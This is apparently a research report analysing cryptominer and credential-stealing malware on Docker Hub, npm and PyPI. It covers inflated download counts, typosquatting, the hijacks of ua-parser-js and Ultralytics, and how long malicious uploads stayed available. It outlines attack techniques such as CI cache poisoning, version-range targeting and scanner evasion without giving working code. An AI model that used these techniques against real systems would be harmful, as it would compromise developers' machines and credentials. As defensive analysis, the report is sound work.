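Another way to test whether millions of pulls mean millions of victims is to divide a campaign's income by its number of pulls. If each pull had put a miner on a new machine, the result would be the average income per victim.

Converting this income into mining time requires an estimate of how fast a typical machine earns Monero. Morin provides the figures for 2022. A free GitHub account came with about 33 hours a month on a two-core machine, which Sysdig valued at $15. Sysdig estimated that mining one Monero coin, then worth $137, would use about $103,000 of GitHub's resources. That is the monthly allowance of nearly 6,900 accounts, or around 230,000 machine-hours. A two-core machine therefore earned about 0.06 cents an hour, or $5 in a year of constant mining.

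| Campaign | Pulls | Income | Income per pull | Two-core machine-hours per pull, at the 2022 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| docker123321 | about 5 million | 545 XMR ($90,000) | 1.8 cents | 25 |
| azurenql | 3.37 million | 525 XMR ($36,000) | 1.1 cents | 36 |
| Unit 42's set | 20 million | $200,000 | 1 cent | no total in coins |
| Flare's AI-themed group | 31,462 | 35–40 XMR ($5,200–6,300) | 17–20 cents | 260–290 |

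With the rounded total of two million pulls from Chitwadgi and Rajewar, the azurenql figure would be 1.8 cents.

The last column is approximate because it applies the 2022 rate to every campaign. Monero released more coins per day in earlier years, so the docker123321 and azurenql miners probably needed fewer hours than the table shows. The figure for Flare's group, which was mining around 2025, could be too high or too low. A server with more cores would also do the same work in less time.

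The azurenql result could mean that 3.4 million machines each mined for about a day and a half, or that far fewer machines mined for months and the rest of the pulls were repeats. Either way, the average number of machines mining at once is the same. If the wallet earned its coins between October 2019 and May 2020, that average was about 20,000 two-core machines, or one for every 160 pulls. If the victims were instead 16-core servers that mined eight times as fast, the average was about 2,600. That is close to the number of exposed Docker servers that Unit 42 found, but the assumptions are too uncertain for the match to mean much.

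Income per pull doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. But miners are built to run unnoticed for a long time, so millions of owners are unlikely to have each removed one after a day or two. That and the small number of exposed servers make the second explanation more likely.

Wallet income is also a flawed measure of what the images earned, and docker123321 is the worst case. Kromtech found the wallet address in a script that one of the account's 17 images, "kk", downloaded after it started. The script ran five mining containers from someone else's repository, bitnn/alpine-xmrig, so pulls of the miner were added to that repository's count. Eight of the 17 images contained no miner and only gave the attacker access to the machine. Dividing the wallet's total by the account's pulls therefore doesn't reliably measure income per pull.

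The azurenql total may leave out income from the attacker's private mining servers. A wallet can also contain coins from attacks that never involved Docker Hub, or from before the account existed.

Flare's AI-themed group earned at least 15 times as many dollars per pull as azurenql. Monero's higher price explains about half of that ratio, which is seven or eight when measured in coins. The miners may have run longer or on bigger machines. Docker's limits may also have prevented the unlimited repeat pulls possible in 2019, which would make the newer count smaller but closer to the number of machines.

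### Download counts on npm and PyPI

Download counts for packages have similar problems. npm's *numeric precision matters*, a 2014 explanation of its statistics, calls them "naïve by design". npm added one to the count each time it successfully sent out a package file, including to build servers, mirrors (copies of the registry that other organisations run) and robots that download every package for analysis. It told package authors to treat the numbers as a rough sign of popularity, not a count of users.

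Mirrors affect a malicious package's download count most in the first hours after publication. According to npm, dozens of servers immediately copied each new package. A malicious package with 50 downloads may therefore have had no victims, because a mirror only stores the file, and an install script doesn't run until someone installs the package from that mirror.

For popular packages, build machines are the larger source of inflated download counts. Sonatype's *What Can We Learn From 200 Billion JavaScript Downloads* quotes npm's Laurie Voss, who calculated that npm's roughly 12 million users had installed an average of 1,000 packages each in a week. Voss added that most people had installed very few, while some build machines had installed tens or hundreds of thousands. Dependencies raise the counts further, because one command can download dozens of packages and each download is counted.

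Counting IP addresses instead would help only partly. npm recorded 3.1 million addresses in March 2016, but some belonged to bots, and others were each shared by tens of thousands of people at a company or university.

PyPI stopped displaying download counts in 2013. The announcement, *PyPI Download Counts*, said that a single known mirroring script accounted for about 25% of downloads at the last check. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* still calls the counts "highly inaccurate". Mirrors and deliberate inflation can raise them, while pip lowers them by reusing saved copies of packages.

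PyPI publishes its download logs, which record the program that made each request. Researchers can use these logs to exclude many of the downloads made by mirrors, which they can't do with Docker Hub's public total. In an example from the Python Packaging User Guide, the testing tool pytest had 26.2 million downloads in 30 days, and 24.3 million of them came from pip. Mirrors and other programs made only about 7% of the downloads of this very popular package.

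The share is likely to be much higher for obscure packages, which include most new malicious uploads. According to PyPI Stats, a website that summarises the logs, mirrors probably inflate the counts of little-used packages. They also hide some of the real use of popular ones, because people who install from a mirror never appear in PyPI's logs. Downloads also jump on the day of a release as mirrors copy the new version, according to the site. It leaves out known mirrors but has no easy way to separate build machines from people.

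Different services can therefore report different totals for the same package. In the 2025 talk *PyPI in the face*, lesteve pointed out that download counts on Pepy, another statistics site, are inflated compared with those on PyPI Stats. Because of a logging fault, PyPI's recorded downloads from before July 26, 2018 are only about a tenth of the real number, so a malicious Python package from 2017 may have reached more machines than its count suggests.

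## How did miners get into npm and PyPI packages?

Intruders who control a server can start a miner from Docker Hub themselves, but a miner in a package usually earns nothing until a developer or their build system installs it. Some attackers imitated popular packages to get theirs installed. Others took over packages that people already used, through either a maintainer's account or the system that builds the releases. At least one wrote a working package and hid a miner inside it.

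### Imitating a known package

In October 2021 one npm account published three packages, klow, klown and okhsa. Sonatype, which sells protection against such packages, describes how they worked in *Newly Found npm Malware Mines Cryptocurrency On Windows, Linux, MacOS Devices* (2021). An install script in klow checked the machine's operating system, downloaded a miner from a server in Russia and started it with the attacker's wallet address. okhsa had almost no code of its own. It opened the Windows Calculator, which security researchers often do as a harmless way to prove they can run code on a machine. It also listed klow as a dependency, so anyone who installed okhsa got the miner too.

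npm soon removed klow. Within hours the author published an identical package called klown and changed okhsa to depend on that instead. Sonatype reported the packages on October 15, and npm took them down the same day.

The page for klown copied the description of ua-parser-js, a popular library that identifies a website visitor's browser and device. But nobody would type "klown" when they meant "ua-parser-js", and Sonatype couldn't tell how the author hoped to attract victims. The Hacker News' *Malicious NPM Packages Caught Running Cryptominer On Windows, Linux, macOS Devices* (2021) lists 112 downloads for okhsa, 4 for klow and 65 for klown. Mirrors probably made many of these downloads, so there may have been almost no real victims.

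The claim that the miner ran on Macs is also doubtful. According to Sonatype, the script gave Macs the same ELF file as Linux machines, and macOS can't run programs in that format.

Earlier in 2021, Sonatype (2021) had found a more convincing imitation on PyPI. A user called nedog123 had uploaded six packages, some as early as April. Two of the names, "mplatlib" and "matplatlib-plus", are easy to confuse with matplotlib, the standard Python library for drawing charts. Two others, "mllearnlib" and "learninglib", sound like machine learning tools.

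Most of the six packages were wrappers that listed another package, maratlib, as a dependency. When pip installed maratlib, it ran build code that fetched a script from GitHub, and the script downloaded a miner. One of the miners, T-Rex, runs on graphics cards. This may explain the choice of package names, since people who do machine learning often have powerful graphics cards.

Sonatype put the total at almost 5,000 downloads, but this counts many installations twice. Installing mplatlib also downloaded maratlib, which raised both counts. Of the total, 2,371 downloads were of maratlib and 2,541 were of the other five packages, so the number of separate installations could be about half the total. The figures also come from Pepy, whose counts tend to be inflated. By the time Sonatype looked, the links to the script on GitHub no longer worked, so the later victims probably got no miner.

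### Taking over a maintainer's account

A week after npm removed klown, someone hijacked ua-parser-js, the library klown had imitated. Rapid7's *NPM Library (ua-parser-js) Hijacked* (2021) reports that ua-parser-js had nearly 8 million downloads a week. At that rate, it was downloaded as many times in about 14 seconds as okhsa, klow and klown were in total.

On October 22, 2021, the attacker used the npm account of the library's developer, Faisal Salman, to publish three malicious versions, 0.7.29, 0.8.0 and 1.0.0. They were available for about four hours. Salman noticed because spam flooded his inbox, presumably to bury any warning emails from npm. He couldn't remove the versions himself, so he reported them to npm as malware and published clean ones with higher numbers.

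It is unclear how the attacker got into the account. Rapid7 found an October 5 post on a Russian hacking forum that offered access to an npm developer's account for $20,000. The seller didn't name the package but said it had more than 7 million installations a week and that the account didn't use two-factor authentication. The description fits ua-parser-js well, but Rapid7 notes that this is not proof.

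The connection to klow and klown is stronger. Sonatype's *Popular npm Project Used by Millions Hijacked in Supply-Chain Attack* (2021) reports that both attacks used the same miner file and nearly identical install scripts, but different wallet addresses. The small packages may have been a rehearsal, which would explain why their author did so little to attract users.

*Node poisoning*, Gallagher's analysis for the security company Sophos, describes what the install script did on each system. It did nothing on Macs. On Linux it looked up the machine's country and stopped if this was Russia, Ukraine, Belarus or Kazakhstan. Otherwise it downloaded XMRig and began mining. On Windows it didn't check the country, and it installed both XMRig and a program that stole passwords from browsers, email programs and Windows' own password store.

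Most of the people who received these versions had not decided to update anything, and many had probably never heard of the library. A typical case would have gone like this:

1. A developer's project lists Karma, a tool for running tests, as a dependency.
2. Karma's manifest lists ua-parser-js, with a range of acceptable versions.
3. npm picks the newest release within that range. Until 12:15 GMT on October 22 this was a harmless release, and for the next four hours it was the attacker's.
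4. npm downloads the release and runs its install script, which starts the miner.

The three version numbers made this more likely to work. A manifest entry such as `~0.7.20` or `^0.7.20` accepts any later release that begins with 0.7, so npm would have chosen 0.7.29. Neither entry accepts 0.8.0 or 1.0.0, but those releases could reach projects with looser ranges and people who asked for the newest version. CNCF's *Compromise of NPM package ua-parser-js* also concludes that the attacker probably chose the numbers to match as many users' version rules as possible.

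Eight million downloads a week is about 190,000 in an average four hours, which is a rough upper limit on the number of malicious installs. The limit could be somewhat higher, because the attack took place on a Friday during European working hours, when traffic was probably above average. But the true number was almost certainly lower.

The weekly download count covers every version of the library, and projects with a lock file would have kept downloading the old one. Mirrors and repeat downloads by build machines also inflate the count. JetBrains, a maker of programming tools that used Karma, warned only users who had run their Karma tests for the first time during the four hours. The miner never started on Macs.

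Gallagher wrote that Sophos had identified relatively few exposed systems. This is only weak evidence that there were few victims, because Sophos mainly sees machines that run its products, and Gallagher notes that many Linux servers have no antivirus software. Nobody has published a full count of victims.

### Compromising the build system

Many projects now publish releases through an automated workflow on a service such as GitHub Actions. The workflow builds the package from source and uploads it to the registry. An attacker who can tamper with the workflow can compromise a release without the maintainer's password.

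In December 2024, a miner got into Ultralytics, a popular Python library for recognising objects in images. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces the first malicious releases to a GitHub workflow that ran automatically when anyone proposed a change to the project. The attacker wrote a proposal that made the workflow run a command, which planted code in a cache of files that later builds reuse. When the maintainers next made a release, the build system added the miner to it.

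The maintainers found the problem and published two clean versions, 8.3.43 and 8.3.44. But the attacker had also obtained an API token, a kind of stored password that lets a program upload to PyPI, and nobody had cancelled it. Two more malicious versions followed. In Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, a report for the security company HiddenLayer, the contents differ from version to version:

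| Version | How it reached PyPI | What it did | When it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | the project's own build workflow | mined Monero on Linux machines and Macs | when a program loaded an image-recognition model |
| 8.3.45 | the leftover token | sent the attacker the machine's environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys | when a program imported the library |
| 8.3.46 | the leftover token | mined Monero on Linux only | when a program imported the library |

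PyPI could tell the two pairs apart using provenance attestations, which are signed statements of the source code and build system that produced a package. The first two versions were malicious, but their attestations correctly showed that they came from the project's real workflow. An attestation can't show whether someone tampered with the build. The later two versions had no attestations and matched no activity in the source code. A tool that expected an attestation could have rejected them, but the usual installers didn't check.

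Ultralytics users noticed the compromise fairly quickly. One complained that the processor was running at 100%, and others saw that the code on PyPI didn't match the code on GitHub (Gooding, 2024, *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*). Some users on Colab, Google's service for running Python in a browser, found that Google had banned them for suspected abuse.

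Version 8.3.45 also left unusually good evidence of where a hijacked package runs. It sent the stolen data to a free website that kept only the first 100 messages, which Schulz and colleagues read. The 100 messages from Linux machines arrived within 43 seconds from 24 internet addresses, and they represent about 50 runs of the malicious code, since each run sent two messages. Of the messages that identified a service, 44 came from GitHub Actions, four from Amazon's SageMaker and two from Colab.

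If these 50 runs are typical, nearly nine in ten took place on automated build machines, which GitHub normally discards when a job ends, so a miner there stops after minutes. Schulz and colleagues estimate one new Linux machine every 0.9 seconds but warn that the rate would not have stayed constant. The 24 addresses also aren't enough to establish that there were 50 separate victims.

Later the same month, an attacker published a malicious version of two packages from Rspack, a tool that combines a website's JavaScript files. The packages had about 394,000 and 145,000 downloads a week (Sonatype, 2024). The malicious version, 1.1.7, installed XMRig. The Rspack team discovered it on December 19, directed new users to the previous version and cancelled its own access tokens.

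The same miner appeared at the same time in Vant, a library of interface components for mobile websites, which had about 46,000 downloads a week. The attacker published ten malicious versions across release lines 2, 3 and 4, so even projects that had stayed on an old line for years would receive a malicious update. The ua-parser-js attack used the same approach.

Rspack and Vant both attributed the miners in their packages to stolen npm tokens. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* traces the Rspack theft to a flawed GitHub workflow in another project. The flaw gave the attacker a maintainer's GitHub token, and the Rspack team confirmed this explanation by email.

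The survey examines how attackers first got in across 18 attacks or groups of attacks on real projects. Five began with phishing emails that tricked maintainers into giving up their logins. Another five, including those on Ultralytics and Rspack, began with workflows that outsiders could trigger. The sample is small and deliberately excludes imitation packages, but it suggests that stronger login security would have prevented only some of these takeovers.

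### Hiding a miner in a working package

The npm package @0xengine/xmlrpc worked as described, letting programs exchange commands over the internet in an old format called XML-RPC, but it also contained a miner. Checkmarx, the security company that discovered the miner, reports in *Dozens of Machines Infected* (2024) that the package first appeared on October 2, 2023, and received 16 updates over the following year.

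The Hacker News (2024) reports that this package's malicious code arrived in version 1.3.4, one day after the first release. Checkmarx presents it as a legitimate package that later turned malicious, but its author had only about a day to build trust before adding the malware. The updates may still have made the package look well maintained.

The package @0xengine/xmlrpc did not need an install script. Its malicious code ran only when someone used a particular feature with the option `--targets`, so a scanner that installed the package and monitored it for a few minutes would have detected nothing. Most users would never type that option, but the attacker also published a tool on GitHub called yawpp, which claimed to check logins for WordPress websites. yawpp listed @0xengine/xmlrpc as a dependency and required `--targets` for its normal work, so everyone who used the tool as intended also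 started the malware.

The miner was hard to notice on the victim's machine too. It ran only after the user had been inactive for a minute, and stopped when the user returned or opened a program that monitors the system.

Checkmarx looked up the attacker's wallet at a mining pool and saw 68 miners connected to it. Some of those machines were probably not infected through npm. Datadog Security Labs' *Getting a taste of your own medicine* (2024) found that the same attacker also spread the same second-stage program through 49 booby-trapped GitHub repositories and phishing emails to academics. Dividing the 68 miners by the npm package's 1,790 downloads gives about 4%, which therefore probably overstates the share of downloads that led to an infection.

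Mining also seems to have been the less valuable part of the operation. Sixty-eight two-core machines mining constantly at the 2022 rate would have earned about $340 a year. Every 12 hours the malware collected login keys and command histories from the infected machines. Datadog counted more than 390,000 stolen logins, apparently for WordPress sites. These most likely came from other criminals, who had used yawpp to test logins they had stolen.

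### How common install scripts are

Several of these packages started their miners during installation, and a study of npm suggests that this was the normal method at the time. In *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?*, Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) examined the manifests of 3,635 malicious packages that npm had given them and found an install script in 3,412 (93.9%). Only 2.2% of the roughly 1.5 million ordinary packages in the study had one.

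The difference is so large that blocking install scripts by default, as npm has done since July 2026, would have stopped most of the malware in the sample. But 93.9% may be too high for npm malware in general, because the sample contains only packages that somebody had caught, and scanners check install scripts closely. Malicious code that runs later is harder to find, so packages like @0xengine/xmlrpc are likely to be missing from the sample.

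An install script by itself isn't much of a warning sign either. The 2.2% amounts to 33,249 packages, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Zahan and colleagues searched these scripts for suspicious commands and file names and got 74 matches, 11 of them malicious.

Attackers have since run malware without install scripts. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* describes a campaign that published more than 700 packages without install scripts within 48 hours. Each package came with instructions for developers to load it in their code, and loading it started the malware. ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* reports that another family of npm malware similarly moved its code from the usual install scripts to other parts of the installation process.

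Some attackers still use the older method, install scripts. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported 33 npm packages whose install scripts collected information about developers' machines. The attackers had given them names that companies might use for their own private packages, and some had version numbers as high as 100.100.100. A package manager that checks both the public registry and the company's private one, and prefers the higher version number, will then download the public package instead of the company's own.

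### From mining to credential theft

Miners are now a small part of the malware on package registries. Sonatype (2025) put them at 4% of the malicious packages it found in the third quarter of 2025, down from 6% in the quarter before. In the same period, according to BetaNews' *Open source malware up 140 percent*, 35% of the packages stole data and nearly 38% were droppers, small programs that download other malware.

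The 4% figure may leave out some miners because the categories overlap. The packages klow, ua-parser-js and @0xengine/xmlrpc all downloaded their miners from elsewhere, so a similar package today could be counted as a dropper instead of a miner.

Data theft was already well ahead of mining on npm in 2021, the year of the ua-parser-js attack. In their npm study from that year, Zahan and colleagues could read the malicious commands in 485 packages. Of these, 344 (71%) sent data from the victim's machine to an outside server, while 115 (24%) downloaded and ran a tool, such as a miner. This doesn't support Sonatype's description of mining as "once a dominant category".

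The change is clearer in attacks on well-known projects. Ultralytics, Rspack and Vant all carried XMRig in December 2024. The major takeovers of 2026 went after credentials, meaning passwords, keys and access tokens:

- In May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a group of tools for building websites, in six minutes. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) describes the result as credential theft and further spread of the malware.
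- In June, an attacker compromised at least 32 packages published under a Red Hat name. Unit 42, which reports the case, writes that malware on npm now gives priority to stealing npm credentials, partly because self-spreading programs use them to infect more packages.
- In July, Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised Asyncapi Npm Packages* (2026) found credential-stealing code in four packages with over 3 million weekly downloads in total.

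Money probably explains much of this. A hijacked package tends to run on build machines, as the Ultralytics messages show, and mining on them earns little. At the 2022 rate, a thousand two-core machines mining for an hour each would earn about 60 cents. But a build machine often has access to the tokens used to publish a project's releases, and one such token can be enough to hijack the next package. If the ua-parser-js attacker really paid $20,000 for the account, 190,000 two-core machines would have had to mine for about a week to earn it back, which may be why the attacker added a password stealer.

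Stealing cryptocurrency directly can also pay far better than mining it. ReversingLabs, another security company, reports that attackers took over two more packages in late 2024 to target users' wallets: the animation plug-in Lottie Player and a library for the Solana cryptocurrency. Sonatype writes that the Lottie Player attack may have cost a single victim more than $723,000. That is over three times the mining income Unit 42 estimated for all 30 of the malicious Docker Hub images it found.

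The exact share of malicious packages that are miners is hard to establish because a few campaigns can dominate the totals. Sonatype (2026) identified 21,764 malicious packages in the first quarter of 2026, bringing its total since 2017 to about 1.35 million. The total reached 1.8 million by the end of June, according to Sonatype's *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* (2026), so the second quarter added around 450,000. Sonatype attributes much of that quarter's activity to large campaigns that abused the registries. Such campaigns could sharply reduce the percentage of miners even if the number of miners did not fall.

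New mining packages still appear. OSV's *MAL-2026-1282* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, describes a PyPI package from March 2026 named "xmrig-miner". Importing it starts a hidden miner that pays into the package author's wallet. Given the name, someone might install it to mine and not realise that the coins go to the author.

OffSeq's *cbc97b7a (npm) · Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the npm package "cbc97b7a", listed in September 2026, has an encoded script in its description field that installs XMRig. The script does nothing until someone decodes and runs it, which developers are unlikely to do by accident. The attacker may therefore have been using npm as free storage for a script to run on machines that were already compromised, much as intruders have used Docker Hub.

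## How long did malicious images and packages stay available?

Malicious uploads have stayed in registries for anywhere from a few hours to more than four years after publication. Hijacked versions of popular npm packages tend to be removed fastest, and miners on Docker Hub have been among the slowest to be removed. A popular package can reach more machines in an hour than an obscure one does in years, so faster removal doesn't necessarily mean less harm.

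### Three clocks

A claim that some malware "lasted a year" can refer to three different periods:

- Detection time runs from publication to the first report that the upload is malicious.
- Removal time runs from that report until the registry takes the upload down.
- Cleanup time runs from the takedown until the last machine stops running the code.

The exposure window is the detection time plus the removal time. Dwell time starts when a particular machine installs the code, while cleanup time starts at the takedown. If a server installs a miner a year before the takedown and its owner deletes it a month afterwards, the dwell time is 13 months and the cleanup time is one month.

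The PyPI package jeilyfish went undetected for 366 days but was removed the day it was reported. It appeared on December 11, 2018, and fetched a script that stole login and encryption keys from Windows machines. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) reports that jeilyfish went unnoticed until a second package, python3-dateutil, listed it as a dependency almost a year later. Both packages were reported and removed on December 12, 2019.

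### The docker123321 timeline

With docker123321, most of the delay came after people had noticed the problem. CyberScoop gives the main dates:

- In May 2017 someone opened the account.
- By August 2017 users were complaining about hidden miners in its images, in tweets and in comments on GitHub.
- In early 2018 two security companies, Sysdig and Fortinet, published reports about the account's malware.
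- In May 2018, about a week after Fortinet's report, Docker removed the account.

Detection took about three months and removal about nine more, so a prompt response to the first complaints would have shortened the exposure window more than better detection could have.

The removal time depends on what counts as a report. A tweet doesn't necessarily reach anyone at Docker who can delete an account, and CyberScoop doesn't say which complaints Docker received or when. The removal took only a week if counted from Fortinet's report.

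The 30 malicious images that Unit 42 described in March 2021 were also slow to disappear. Palo Alto Networks reports that images from all but one of the accounts were still on Docker Hub when the findings came out. The exception was "xmrigdocker", whose owner had apparently withdrawn the images. Docker may have deleted the rest soon afterwards, but the mining operations behind the images had already been running for at least two years when the findings came out.

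### Why removal cleans no machine

Deleting an image from Docker Hub does not affect copies that machines have already pulled. Running containers keep running, and a machine can start new ones from its saved copy.

npm and pip also copy a package's files onto the user's machine, where they stay until someone deletes them. Uninstalling a malicious package may not stop the malware, because many of these packages only download it to another place on the disk, where it keeps running after the package is gone.

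The registry can stop new downloads and warn people, but it cannot delete anything from machines that have already downloaded a malicious image or package. The owner of each machine has to remove it, so cleanup time ranges from close to zero on a temporary build machine to possibly years on a forgotten server.

Few people have tried to measure cleanup time. One research team checked how often customers of a large internet provider looked up domains that malicious packages contacted. A domain used by the package rest-client had ten lookups in August 2019, the month the malicious version was uploaded and removed, and almost none in September. A domain used by AndroidAudioRecorder still had lookups in September 2019, nine months after the package's removal. The records ended that month, so the lookups may have continued.

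These lookups suggest infections but don't prove them, since a security researcher's test machine would make the same requests. The team found no public advisory about AndroidAudioRecorder, so its victims may never have known they were infected.

Payout records could be a better measure for miners. If a wallet used in only one campaign kept earning at a mining pool after the takedown, some machines must still have been mining for it.

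### Copies outside the registry

A removed package can also infect new machines if copies remain elsewhere. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) searched 14 PyPI mirrors for 2,035 malicious packages. The mirror at Tsinghua University in Beijing had 1,661 of them, or 82%. The Chinese company Tencent's mirror had 67%, and Kakao's South Korean mirror had 11%.

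Mirrors don't always copy PyPI's deletions. Guo and colleagues report that Bandersnatch, a common mirroring program, may leave deleted packages in place. A developer whose computer is set to use such a mirror can install malware that PyPI removed long ago.

The 82% is probably too high for malicious packages in general. Guo and colleagues collected many of their samples from mirrors, including Tsinghua's, because PyPI had already deleted the originals. A package that had vanished from every mirror was therefore much less likely to enter the sample. The large differences between mirrors are harder to explain this way, because Alibaba's mirror was also a source but had only five of the packages. Either it deletes packages when PyPI does or it stores far fewer packages.

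Malicious code can also survive inside other software. Ohm and colleagues describe an npm package, eslint-config-airbnb-standard, whose developers bundled in a malicious version of another package, eslint-scope, and published the release a day after the malware in eslint-scope became public. Similarly, Prevasio found the npm malware flatmap-stream inside Docker Hub images.

### From hours to years

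The malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests, were among the fastest to be removed. In March 2026, attackers published two versions that installed a remote access trojan, a program that lets someone else control the machine. Microsoft (2026) attributes the attack to a North Korean state group and says axios is downloaded over 70 million times a week. According to R-fx Networks, users first reported the problem at about 02:00 UTC, and the malicious versions were gone by 03:29.

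Less popular packages can stay up much longer. ITPro describes ten npm packages that stole passwords and other credentials and had names similar to those of well-known libraries. They were still available more than four months after their publication on July 4.

The table compares these cases with the main mining campaigns and with function-flag, an npm package from the MALFEX campaign. "At least" means that the upload was still available at the last check or that its exact publication time is unclear.

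| Upload | What it installed | Exposure window | Reach | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two axios versions (npm, 2026) | remote access trojan | at least 1.5 hours | over 70 million downloads a week, all versions | users' reports, then removal |
| Three ua-parser-js versions (npm, 2021) | miner, plus a password stealer on Windows | about 4 hours | nearly 8 million downloads a week, all versions | the maintainer noticed and told npm |
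| Ten imitation packages (npm) | credential stealer | at least 4 months | over 9,900 downloads | still up when researchers asked npm to act |
| docker123321 (Docker Hub, 2017–2018) | miners and lasting server access | about a year | about 5 million pulls | Docker removed the account after Fortinet's report |
| function-flag (npm, 2024) | unidentified Windows program | at least 2 years | 37,419 downloads | still up on October 7, 2026 |
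| Unit 42's 30 images (Docker Hub, reported 2021) | miners | unknown for each image; the operations ran for at least 2 years | 20 million pulls | one owner withdrew images; the rest were still up |
| Flare's 64 images (Docker Hub, 2021) | miners | at least 4 years and 3 months | 6.5 million pulls | no removal reported by December 2025 |

The images in Flare's report were available for more than four years, from the last upload on September 15, 2021, to the report on December 22, 2025. The first image was almost three months older. Morag calls the group dormant and gives no dates for the pulls, so most of the mining could have taken place in the first few months.

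These images appeared only three months after Unit 42 publicly reported miners on Docker Hub. Only their names disguised them, yet whatever Docker did in response to the report evidently didn't catch them.

How long a malicious image or package stays available is a poor guide to its reach. At its average rate, axios gets about 620,000 downloads in 89 minutes, the time between the first report and the removal. By comparison, function-flag took more than two years to get as many downloads as axios normally gets in five and a half minutes. The number of malicious axios installs was probably much lower than 620,000, as with ua-parser-js.

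In the study of domain lookups, malicious packages with more downloads tended to survive for fewer days. The researchers suggested that this was because popular packages have more users who might notice something wrong. An attacker on npm or PyPI can therefore usually expect a widely downloaded package to be removed sooner than one with few downloads.

The Docker Hub campaigns may fit this pattern despite their millions of pulls over several years. If intruders made many of those pulls themselves, the images had far fewer users who might complain than the pull counts suggest.

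### The MALFEX campaign

The MALFEX campaign ran on npm for about three years before security companies exposed it. The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026) describes it as apparently the work of one person, who had published 12 packages since August 2023. CloudSEK and Checkmarx, which named the campaign, identified eight of the packages as malicious.

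None of the eight packages is known to install a miner. Three load Overlord, an open-source remote access trojan. Another three work together to install a program that steals data from web browsers, cryptocurrency wallets, Discord and Telegram. The seventh, function-flag, downloads a Windows program that nobody has publicly identified, and the eighth, function-color, only lists function-flag as a dependency. MALFEX is therefore evidence about how long malware can last on npm, but not about mining.

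The total of 40,767 downloads is also misleading about the campaign. function-flag accounts for 92% of them, and the other seven packages had 3,348 combined. Over 27 months, function-flag averaged about 45 downloads a day. Mirrors and security scanners could have made many of those downloads, and the malware only affects Windows.

Several other packages lasted only days. The timeline in The Hacker News' *MALFEX npm Package 'imgdecode' Hides Shellcode Loader in Windows Native Addon* (2026) shows how quickly the operator replaced them:

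1. On September 26, 2026, the operator published three packages that worked together: cdn-img-fetch, img-to-native and native-runner.
2. On September 28 npm removed img-to-native and native-runner, but not cdn-img-fetch.
3. Early on September 30 the operator published replacements for both, called imgbundle and runhelper. runhelper disappeared from npm about twelve and a half hours later.
4. That evening the operator published imgdecode, which did a similar job by a different method.
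5. npm removed imgbundle on October 7 and cdn-img-fetch on October 8.
6. On October 11 the operator released a new version of imgdecode. It was still available on October 17, with 979 downloads.

The exposure windows in this list range from half a day to at least 17 days, but the operator was active on npm throughout. A campaign can continue even if the registry removes each package fairly promptly, because creating a new account and package takes little effort. The operator didn't hide the connection between its accounts. The one behind imgdecode was called "malfexteste8", and earlier ones included "malfexteste2", "malfexteste3" and "malfexteste4".

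*MALFEX npm Attack Spreads Windows RAT, Steals Discord and Browser Data* (Ahmed, 2026) reported CloudSEK's findings about the campaign on September 30. A week later, function-flag, by far the most downloaded of the packages, was still on npm. *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) adds that public security advisories didn't cover all of the threats. Many companies find bad packages by comparing what they have installed with a list of advisories, so they could miss some during cleanup.

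Attackers can republish old malware as well as write new packages. Aikido's *A Shai-Hulud npm payload came back 111 days later* reports that a known copy of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm, reappeared on the registry after 111 days. npm's malware scanning should have detected it but did not.

### What larger samples show

Individual cases become news partly because they are unusual, so they are a poor guide to how long the typical malicious package stays available. Ohm and colleagues tried to measure this using 174 packages from npm, PyPI and RubyGems (Ruby's registry), dating from November 2015 to November 2019. On average, a package was first publicly reported 209 days after its publication. The median was 67 days, and the maximum was 1,216, or about three years and four months.

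This is detection time rather than the full time a package was available. Ohm and colleagues took the end date from public advisories, and a registry may remove a package before or after an advisory comes out.

The mean is three times the median because a minority of packages went undetected for an extremely long time. The 174 packages went undetected for a total of about 36,400 days. Half of them lasted 67 days or less, so together they account for at most 5,800 of those days, or 16%. The other half averaged at least 350 days each. The oldest package alone adds seven days to the mean.

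The median is more useful for judging how long a single uploaded package is likely to last, and the mean is better for estimating how much malware a registry contains at any moment. If attackers upload ten packages a month and each lasts 209 days on average, about 70 will be available on a typical day, and most of those will be long-lived.

The 174 packages in the sample also amount to only about 38 separate cases, because Ohm and colleagues found that 157 of them belonged to 21 groups with shared code or dependencies. The largest group had 36 packages, published in two bursts that took 45 minutes altogether. Whoever discovers one package in a group that large will probably find the rest on the same day, so a single discovery can strongly affect the median.

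The team knew of 469 malicious packages but could obtain the code of only 174, mostly from old mirrors and archives because the registries had deleted the originals. A package that was available for months was more likely to be archived than one that was available for an hour, so the average availability time is probably too high.

The domain-lookup study also examined a larger set of 651 malicious packages from the same three registries and found that 20% had stayed available for over 400 days and had more than 1,000 downloads. These figures are from August 2019, when none of the three registries claimed to check uploads for malware and all relied on users to report it.

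Guo and colleagues compared the release, discovery and last download of 861 malicious packages, using somewhat newer data from PyPI. Detection took more than two months for 28% of them, compared with more than 67 days for about half of Ohm and colleagues' sample. This could mean that people were finding malware faster by 2023, but the two samples come from different sources and only the older one includes npm.

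The same data show that downloads continued after discovery. For 72% of the packages, the time from discovery to the last download was longer than the time from release to discovery. This is a weak measure of continued use, because one download by a bot or a researcher a year later would extend the period by a year. A better sign is that 31% of the packages were downloaded more than 100 times after discovery.

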